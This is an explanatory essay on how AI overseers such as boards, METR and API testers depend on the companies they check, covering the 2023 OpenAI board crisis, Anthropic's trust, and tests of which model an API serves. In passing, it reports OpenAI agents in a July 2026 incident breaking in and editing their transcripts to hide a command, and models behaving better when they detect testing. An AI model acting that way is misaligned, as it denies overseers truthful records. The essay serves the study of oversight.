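# AI oversight that runs on infrastructure the overseen party controls

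## What an overseer borrows from the party it oversees

AI oversight means checking how AI companies and AI systems behave. The overseer can be a company board, a government institute, an outside testing organisation or a program that watches AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software). The overseen party is the company or AI system being checked. Overseers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, rarely own the equipment they work with. The model runs on its developer's computers, the developer's software records what the model did, and a contract with the developer often limits what the overseer may publish. An overseer can therefore be a separate organisation with its own money and still depend on the overseen party for most of what it knows.

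Outside evaluators sometimes rely on the AI company they are evaluating for equipment, workspace and records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did so at two companies in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a METR team company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR also investigated a July 2026 break-in by agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the team worked at first from files OpenAI had selected with a search.

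*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, which seldom show under what conditions a company ran its tests or whether it played down bad results. An outsider who tests the public product depends little on the company but also learns little about it, and deeper access usually brings more dependence.

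### What an overseer needs, and who supplies it

An overseer needs computing power, records of what happened, a private channel to its colleagues, a way to publish, and access to the system it checks. For a frontier model, the developer usually has some control over all five.

Access is most often through an API (application programming interface), which lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's computers and receive its replies. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) used an API to test the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and Anthropic provided a small amount of further information. Black-box access lets testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine its internal workings.

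An API user has to trust the developer about which model is answering. During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These copies are called checkpoints, and two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently. An ordinary API reply includes no proof of which checkpoint produced it.

Open-weight models are the exception. Anyone can download their parameters, so a tester can run the model on their own machines, hold the version fixed, repeat a test a year later and keep the developer from seeing any of the testing. Most leading developers do not offer this for their best models, partly because the largest models need racks of specialised chips that few evaluators own, and partly for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two grounds for keeping safety-relevant information private: some of it could help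 malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, agree that many of these details are legitimately confidential.

Having the weights would still leave many questions about a company open, such as those about its training methods, its safeguards and the models it uses only internally. After the July incident, METR listed what a thorough outside investigation requires. According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, investigators need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches through the training data. Only the developer can grant any of these. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, all the non-public evidence it received came from Anthropic, in the form of existing internal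 documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

Computing power is mainly a matter of cost. Developers measure model use in tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word. METR runs on donations but accepts free access and tokens from the companies whose models it studies. It estimates that it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's free API credits in six days of work on the July incident.

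The developer's machines generate all these records and usually store them too. A log lists a system's events as it runs, such as which program started, which file changed and at what time. A transcript records a single AI agent's reasoning and actions in order. The reasoning is called the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. Chains of thought are valuable to investigators because they can reveal why an agent did something. Developers guard them closely, and OpenAI capped the number of verbatim excerpts that METR could print.

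Evaluators also need to talk among themselves, to share a suspicion or argue over a draft before the company hears of it. If they use the company's laptops and network, the company can log their traffic. A developer can reasonably prefer this arrangement for security, because it keeps the developer's secrets on its own hardware, and evaluators' machines attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in a security update that thieves stole one of its API keys, which give access to a paid account, in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it counted both episodes as near-misses.

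In return for access, developers often ask for a say over what METR publishes, even on its own website. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review outright and to redact any part of it. The terms were different for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings relied on the redacted material. Developers negotiate such contracts one at a time, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. They also note that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

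### How dependence does harm

Dependence can spoil oversight in six ways: withholding, selection, alteration, watching, withdrawal of access and self-censorship.

A company can withhold information from the overseer, or show it to the overseer and withhold it from everyone else. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could not learn of anything it left out. In the later assessment, METR saw the underlying evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions but must trust METR for much of the reasoning behind them.

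The records a company hands over can mislead an overseer even if every one is genuine, because the company selects them. If it searches its logs for words that signal misconduct, it will find the agents that used those words and miss any that misbehaved without using them. The timing of access can also limit what an overseer sees. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Some of the most severe risks may arise long before then, while a company uses a model internally.

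Alteration means changing records or inventing them. A company could doctor its own logs, and an AI agent under oversight may be able to tamper with them without the company's knowledge. Some of the OpenAI agents in the July incident did this on a small scale by making their transcripts show a different command from the one that had run.

The overseen party can also watch the overseer. Whoever runs an API receives every question a tester sends through it, and whoever manages a laptop can find out which files its user opened. A company could use this information to learn what an evaluator suspects and prepare for it, or to train its next model on the test questions. The model itself may also recognise that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it does in ordinary use. Apollo Research lists this recognition, called evaluation awareness, among the limits of final-checkpoint testing.

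The company can also end the arrangement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." This seems right as a description of voluntary access, but the access may still have some value as a check. A company that throws out its evaluators does some damage to its reputation, provided the evaluators are free to say what happened. How much damage is hard to know in advance.

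An overseer that fears losing access may begin to soften its reports. This self-censorship is the hardest of the six to detect, because nobody can compare the published report with the one a less worried author would have written. The available evidence comes from overseers who admit to the pressure. In its report on the July incident, METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in again, and that these considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive claims. METR deserves credit for the admission, which also confirms that the pressure can affect a report even when the evaluator takes no payment from the company.

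Little of this requires bad faith. An engineer who builds a keyword search may choose sensible keywords and still miss a fifth of the relevant agents. A lawyer who strikes out a paragraph may only want to keep information from competitors. A machine can lose the last few minutes of a log when it restarts. In each case the overseer gets incomplete information and often can't independently find out how much is missing.

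This dependence also hurts honest companies. Outsiders who cannot check a record independently cannot tell whether it has been doctored, so a developer that has behaved well cannot prove it. A veto creates doubt even when it isn't used. Anthropic neither redacted nor vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but a reader who knows it could have vetoed the review cannot tell whether other reviews written under similar terms were never published.

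### Three kinds of independence

Professional codes for auditors treat independence as a property of people and money that an auditor either has or lacks. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too coarse for AI. They distinguish three kinds of independence and grade each separately.

*Principal independence* is the degree to which someone other than the overseen party appoints, pays and directs the overseer. An evaluator funded by donations has more of it than one funded by fees from the companies it tests. Funding is only one factor. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

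*Substrate independence* is the degree to which an overseer's tools use different models, software and hosting from what they check, so that the two don't fail together. A trick that works on an agent will tend to work on a monitoring program built on the same model. A person who repeats the check by hand shares none of those components with the agent.

*Evidence independence* is the degree to which the overseen party could not have altered or invented the records undetected. A log that the company can edit at will offers very little of it. If the company sends a digital fingerprint of each day's log to an outside witness, later changes can be detected because the altered log will no longer match its fingerprint. But the log could still have been false when the company wrote it.

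An overseer can be financially independent of a developer yet depend on it almost entirely for tools and evidence. For example, a donation-funded evaluator might use the developer's own model to read the developer's logs. The model may have the same blind spots as the system it examines, and the developer could have changed the logs. More access alone does not fix this. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that an auditor with white-box access still has weak evidence if nobody outside the company can vouch for the files.

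### Integrity and coverage

Evidence independence concerns a record's integrity, meaning whether anyone could have changed it. This is separate from coverage, which is whether the record includes everything it should. A company can hand over unedited transcripts but leave out half of the agents, or hand over a transcript for every agent after editing some of them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the gap with measurements from a provider of verification tools, which had observed 3,413 public web addresses 4,734 times and stored a fingerprint of each response. The provider had to exclude 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the response. For 74 of them, the tool had recorded exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read at once. A fingerprint of such a response is correct, and an outside witness could sign it, but it covers only the part of the response before the cut-off.

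Stronger protection against tampering would not have exposed these failures, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also want every important record to carry a statement of its scope. The statement would cover whether the observation finished, what population the record came from, and what someone left out and why. They keep it separate from their grades for independence because they reason that protecting a record from tampering doesn't make it complete, and that a complete record can still be false.

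Fingerprints and signatures are a defence against alteration, but they do not show whether transcripts were withheld or selectively supplied. An evaluator who receives 300 correctly signed transcripts cannot tell from them whether 300 agents ran or 3,000. To check coverage, an overseer needs some outside knowledge of what should exist, such as a count of how many agents ran that does not come from the people who supplied the transcripts.

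Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Only at the highest level can the auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and placed the best existing practice at the lowest level.

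## The OpenAI board in 2023 and company boards since

A company's board of directors has more legal power over the company than any outside evaluator. It can dismiss the chief executive and investigate without anyone's permission. But most directors work part-time, and they learn about the company largely from the executives they supervise. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, but by November 21 OpenAI had decided to rehire him.

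OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit arm. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human abilities) benefits all of humanity, and its directors owed their duty to that mission, not to investors. Three of the six directors helped run the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were from outside the company. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman.

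The directors had few resources of their own for overseeing the company. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the nonprofit had no full-time employees until recently. A director who wanted documents read or staff interviewed had to ask people who worked for Altman, hire outsiders, or do it themselves.

Much of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Thousands of pages of evidence, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, became public in January 2026 (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). At the trial that spring, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Those claims concerned charitable trust and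 unjust enrichment, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors. The witnesses spoke under oath, but some had interests in the outcome. Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time of the dismissal, and he testified that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

### What the directors knew

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Toner, who found out from screenshots on Twitter, said this in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, a 2024 episode of The TED AI Show, and again under oath for the trial. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, she testified that she wasn't surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." She concluded that Altman had little motivation to help the board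 oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about not being told. Musk's lawyers represented Zilis, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

Toner's account of the safety processes is more serious than the missed announcement, which could have been a lapse, since few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular. She said on the podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors had basically no way to know how well those processes worked. She also said that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI startup fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

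McCauley gave similar testimony, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. When she joined in 2018 she was cautiously optimistic about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors, but it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023, she testified, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She said their concerns included lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior staff.

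Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, gave the directors a right to inspect the company's records for purposes reasonably related to their job. But that right is little help when directors don't know what to ask for, such as when nobody has told them about a product launch. The records also came from the company. In the terms of the previous section, the board had considerable principal independence, since the outside directors did not work for Altman and could remove him, but very little evidence independence.

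### Sutskever's memo

The case against Altman reached the outside directors through Sutskever. He testified in an October 2025 deposition that they had asked him to collect screenshots supporting concerns he had already raised with them. He believed the request most likely came from D'Angelo. Sutskever, who wanted the board to dismiss Altman, wrote a 52-page memo in response. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

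Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors. Altman and Brockman both sat on the board, so they would have received anything sent to the full board. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, Altman would have found a way to make them disappear. Sutskever used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman, and at the deposition his lawyer could say only that "various lawyers" had a copy.

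The disappearing email is the best-documented channel the directors used. There is also testimony about talks among the outside directors and Sutskever before the dismissal, and calls among board members over the weekend after it. Much less is public about what minutes the directors kept, or whether their other communications passed through accounts and devices that OpenAI could monitor. The law firm that later reviewed the dismissal interviewed advisers to the directors, but OpenAI's published summary of the review does not name them or describe their advice.

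Nearly all the evidence in the memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from her. Nobody appears to have claimed that the screenshots were fake, but the directors saw only the messages Murati had kept and passed on, and had no independent way to find any others.

Some of the memo's claims reached the directors third-hand. One was that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, and the memo attributed it to a conversation she had had with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it or speak to several other employees whom the memo named as witnesses. When asked why not, he said "it didn't occur to me."

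The weakness is clearest in the part about safety. The memo discussed whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023, had to go through the deployment safety board, a panel that reviewed models before release. At the trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Sutskever, who was both chief scientist and a director, testified that he did not know whether the panel had reviewed it. He had also believed he knew whether Altman supported a review, but later realised that he had only heard about it from others. If the directors had been able to read the panel's register of decisions, they could have quickly found out whether it had reviewed the model.

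### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with $13 billion invested since 2019, and supplied the computing power for its models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and so had diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams. GeekWire reported that he called the result "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted Microsoft to have access to the intellectual property from the partnership. Luciano-Adams reports that under a 2023 agreement Microsoft also held exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology and could place 20 of its own engineers in OpenAI's operations. A memo to Microsoft's board that January set a target return of $92 billion. Microsoft therefore had much to lose if OpenAI stopped working, but could have continued much of the work itself.

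When the board dismissed Altman, its position was stronger than it later appeared. Employees who resigned in protest would normally have lost access to OpenAI's models and the computers that ran them, and replacing these would have taken a lot of money and time. The directors could reasonably expect most staff to complain but stay. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

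By November 18 Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for Altman's team, and he offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left OpenAI. Employees who accepted would work for Microsoft, which owned the computers OpenAI used and had rights to its technology. They now had much less to lose by resigning, which made a threat to resign easier to believe. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

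The offer also changed what the directors would achieve by refusing to reinstate Altman. At first they were choosing between OpenAI with Altman and OpenAI with a different chief executive. If most of the staff followed Altman to Microsoft, he would be doing much the same work at a company where the nonprofit had no authority. Directors who wanted the technology to stay under a charity's control could easily think this worse than taking him back. Toner said the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission.

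It even weakened the board's last resort, letting the company fail. According to Sutskever, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense if OpenAI's collapse would have stopped or slowed work that the directors thought unsafe, but much of that work could now have moved to Microsoft. Nadella's testimony supports this reading. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports him saying that if OpenAI imploded, Microsoft would still have its stake in the technology: "It all just doesn't disappear."

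The directors looked for another partner. Sutskever recalled a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over leadership of OpenAI. He opposed the idea, and the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Nadella described his motives differently. He testified that he had no advance notice of the dismissal and made the offer because employees were already planning to leave. He said he wanted to stop them from starting a company or joining a rival such as Google, and to help the board "get control of their own employees." Both accounts could be true, because an offer meant to keep a team together can also weaken the board that the team is defying. Other companies would probably have hired many of the same people, but none of them was already running OpenAI's technology on its computers.

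Microsoft also had a say in who oversaw OpenAI next. In the days after the dismissal, Nadella objected to two possible directors, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. He said he proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety." According to GeekWire, he explained that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Bret Taylor, who became the new chair, testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. By then, the outgoing directors had lost most of their bargaining power.

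### The WilmerHale review

On December 8, 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives, and read more than 30,000 documents. It briefed the committee several times. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long, and the board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman. OODAloop (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish an investigation report.

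WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to his removal. It found that the directors had stated their reasons accurately and acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman answer their concerns. The firm concluded that the board had not removed him over concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers or partners.

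This and Toner's complaint about inaccurate safety information can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A director may have no particular fear about a product and still be unable to trust what the chief executive reports about it. The board relied on Altman for most of its information, so when it lost trust in him, it lost confidence in nearly everything it knew about the company, including how well the safety processes worked.

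WilmerHale may well have done careful work, but readers cannot check any of this from the summary. It left out what had caused the loss of trust, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, and did not say how WilmerHale chose its documents or who searched for them, so outsiders cannot judge their coverage. Zilis testified that, in her view, the firm had not shared what really happened with the public. Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of the committee's members, Taylor and Larry Summers, but said he was too removed from the process to judge its integrity. The committee belonged to a board formed under the deal that brought Altman back.

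### Was it simply a badly run dismissal?

Altman denies the central accusation. At the trial he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said there had been misunderstandings, that he had not tried to deceive the board, and that it had handled his removal badly. OpenAI has said little about the details. In response to Toner's podcast interview, the company said it was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

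Some of the board's allies also blamed its methods. Sutskever called the process rushed and attributed this to the directors' inexperience in board matters. Murati had supplied most of the board's evidence and had serious complaints about Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her concern about his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." Yet she wanted him back, and testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted." Nadella couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors and called the affair "amateur city."

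Altman could reach people inside OpenAI more easily than the directors could. He texted Murati, who was briefly chief executive, to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. According to Fortune (2026), she answered, "Sam this is very bad." McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup."

Poor preparation explains a good part of what happened. Without an office or a budget, the directors could still have questioned more witnesses, asked Altman for his side and prepared a fuller explanation for staff. The need for secrecy excuses some of these omissions, since interviewing any executive might have alerted Altman, but Sutskever did not give secrecy as the reason for his own omissions. A better-prepared board might have kept Murati and some of the staff on its side, but it would still have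 depended on Microsoft for computing power, which preparation probably could not have changed in time.

### OpenAI's safety committee and foundation

When it published the WilmerHale summary, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new board committees and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline most directly addresses the board's problem in 2023, because staff can use it to report concerns without first persuading an executive to pass them on. Its value depends on who receives the reports and whether that person can investigate, but OpenAI did not say either in the announcement. In May 2026 the US House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and for documents going back to 2015 about a board audit committee that reviews conflicts of interest, including Altman's.

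OpenAI restructured again in 2025, with the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it and owns 26 percent. Microsoft owns 27 percent.

All but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, the foundation's body for overseeing AI safety. Because Kolter isn't a director of the company, he owes no duty to its shareholders, but he also doesn't automatically receive its board papers, so some other arrangement has to supply them. Taylor testified that the nonprofit board must have this committee and the company's board need not. In the testimony that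 Courthouse News reported, he didn't explain what managers must tell the committee or whether it can hire its own staff and lawyers.

The overlap between the two boards is useful because seven of the foundation's eight directors are entitled to information about the company as members of its board. But Altman is one of the seven, so the foundation's board has the same difficulty as the 2023 board if it needs to discuss him in private. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, asked whether the nonprofit really controls the company or the company controls the nonprofit. Musk lost the case, but the question is fair because the two boards have nearly the same members.

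The foundation can afford its own investigators. OpenAI's representatives have valued its stake in the company at close to $200 billion. Its stated programmes cover AI resilience, life sciences and help for other nonprofits, so its staff do not necessarily check on OpenAI. Most of its wealth is OpenAI stock, so delaying a profitable model could cost the foundation a great deal.

OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft. The two companies recently amended their partnership so that Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can offer all its products through any cloud provider. A future board in a similar dispute could therefore seek computing power from another provider. But moving a frontier developer's work to new machines would probably take longer than the four days the 2023 board had.

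### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave the power to appoint most of its directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent group of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a public share offering, sets out the Trust's current powers. The Trust holds Class T shares, which generally let it elect and remove a majority of the board but carry no economic rights and no vote on other stockholder matters. When Anthropic announced an appointment to the Trust, it explained that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose new trustees in consultation with it.

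On paper the trustees are financially more independent than OpenAI's foundation, which would lose money if the company's value fell. Their access to information is less certain. The filing's opening description covers their power over appointments but includes no right to particular records. The directors they elect can inspect the company's books under Delaware law but still get most of their information from management, and the trustees are one step further away. The Trust also advises the board and Anthropic's leadership, which presumably requires regular briefings that the company would also prepare. The trustees could compare those briefings with another source if the outside evaluators who work inside Anthropic reported directly to the trustees.

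In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped design the Trust say it has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with a narrow set of administrative powers. This falls short of a staff that could investigate a safety incident. Neither that description nor the opening of the share-offering document shows that the trustees have a budget or separate lawyers.

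Other stockholders can limit what the Trust does. In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of them could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew over time. Under the 2026 filing, a company organised by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, which elects every director the Trust does not choose. Employees hold another class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." If he is right about the votes, Anthropic's staff have a formal part in the kind of decision that OpenAI's staff could influence only by threatening to leave.

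The trustees also need a standard for judging management. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), legal and policy experts say that the company's governance structure gives it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come if public benefit becomes costly. A trustee who objected at that point would rely on the company for both the measure of benefit and the figures.

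Anthropic's suppliers are also among its investors and lenders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that under the filing most shares held by strategic business partners carry no vote, and that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12 percent. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and $42 billion of notes from the chipmaker Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent, according to the same article. Voting restrictions would not have stopped Microsoft in 2023, because its influence came from its computers, licence and job offers. Anthropic has more than one supplier, so perhaps no single firm has as much leverage over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI. But if the Trust's directors dismissed Anthropic's chief executive against the wishes of the staff, more than one of those suppliers could afford to hire everyone who left.

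## Testing a model through its developer's API

Outside testers have none of a board's legal powers, but anyone with an account can question a model that its developer sells through an API. The tester chooses the questions and how to grade the answers, but almost everything in between happens on the developer's computers.

### From question to published score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a new model can fix a certain kind of software bug. The evaluator writes a set of tasks, opens an account and sends the first task along with the model's name.

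A tester's API account is subject to terms of service, which the developer writes and can enforce by closing the account. The terms may also restrict who can test the model at all. For example, OpenAI warns that using its API from an unsupported country may lead to suspension (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, *Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026).

The task then usually passes through a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests. Another filter may check the answer. An evaluator that gets a refusal may not know whether the model couldn't do the task or a filter stopped it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why tests of the public product can miss what a model can do.

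Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, can make test results less precise. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a tester needs many attempts. If a model succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. With 200 successes in 400 attempts, the range narrows to between 45 and 55 percent.

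Testing a model through its developer's API costs money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts free tokens but no payment for its evaluations, so it earns nothing by pleasing a developer. But the developer decides how many free tokens to give, and an evaluator that has planned a large test around them would struggle to replace them at short notice. METR lists nine evaluations between March 2023 and April 2025 and marks seven as partnerships with the developer. The other two were of open-weight models from DeepSeek.

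Depending on the contract, the developer may keep the questions it receives, and the UK government's AI institute has asked developers not to log its tests. The developer has the least control over marking the answers, because the evaluator can do that on its own machines. The developer may regain some control at the end if the evaluator signed an agreement that lets it approve the report.

The developer can also cut off access before the evaluator has time to repeat a surprising result. Before a release, the schedule often leaves too little time for this anyway. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

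### Which model is answering?

The model name in an API request is only a label, and the developer's software selects which weights handle the request. A company might send some requests to a smaller model to save money, or to a less busy one when demand is high. It might also use a quantised copy, which stores the weights with less numerical precision and is cheaper to run. More worrying for a safety test, the developer could serve a checkpoint that behaves better than the one customers will get.

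Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5 percent of the time. A hidden instruction could also make several models claim to be Meta's Llama.

A better method compares many answers from the API with many from a trusted copy of the model. This is called a two-sample test, and it checks whether two samples could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a version for language models in *Model Equality Testing*. They took 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected 250 continuations from each source, an average of 10 per passage, each up to 50 tokens long.

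They then measured how similar the continuations were by counting the positions at which two of them had the same token. If A is the trusted copy and B is the API, the distance between them is:

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

For example, suppose two continuations of the same passage from A match at 12 positions on average, and so do two from B. If one from A and one from B also match at 12 on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, which suggests two different models.

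Some distance will appear by chance even when the models are identical. To allow for this, the tester can split all the continuations at random into two new groups and measure the distance again, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the original distance is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ. An API that serves the expected model will still fail about one test in 20.

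With 10 continuations per passage, the test detected quantised models and watermarked models, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern, at a median rate of 77.4 percent. It detected the mildest form of quantisation much less often. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it caught every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of some swaps within the Llama family.

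Gao and colleagues then ran the test on 31 commercial APIs for Llama models, offered by nine companies. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the answers were as far from the published model's as a different model's would be. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together AI's APIs passed. The paper discloses this and says that the work was not shared with any of the companies before publication. The team released its code so that others can repeat the audit.

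Later tests are cheaper. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model picks from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. The test repeats five such questions 50 times each and compares how often each option comes up. It produced strong evidence for nearly all of the 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. For the four models with calculated costs, the audit reached the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost less than five US cents.

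### How a substitution can escape the tests

These results are for a provider that substitutes every answer and does not try to hide it. When Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that sent only a fifth of requests to a quantised model, Gao and colleagues' method flagged it about as often as it would have flagged an honest provider.

Honest providers also differ in how random they make the answers, what standing instructions they add and what hardware they use. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from the same model on the researchers' own machines. A sensitive test will therefore flag some honest providers, and loosening it enough to pass them will let some dishonest ones through.

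In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies measured how much this tolerance weakens detection. It required every test to accept between 16 and 19 legitimate ways of running a model. With 200 requests, two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues', then caught none of the providers that substituted 10 percent of their answers.

TokenRhythm's own method runs a local copy of the model the provider claims to serve and scores how surprising each of the API's answers would be if that model had written it. It adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, then counts the individual answers that remain very surprising. With 200 requests, it detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9 percent of the time. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release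 of the same model, the detection rate was zero, even with twice as many requests.

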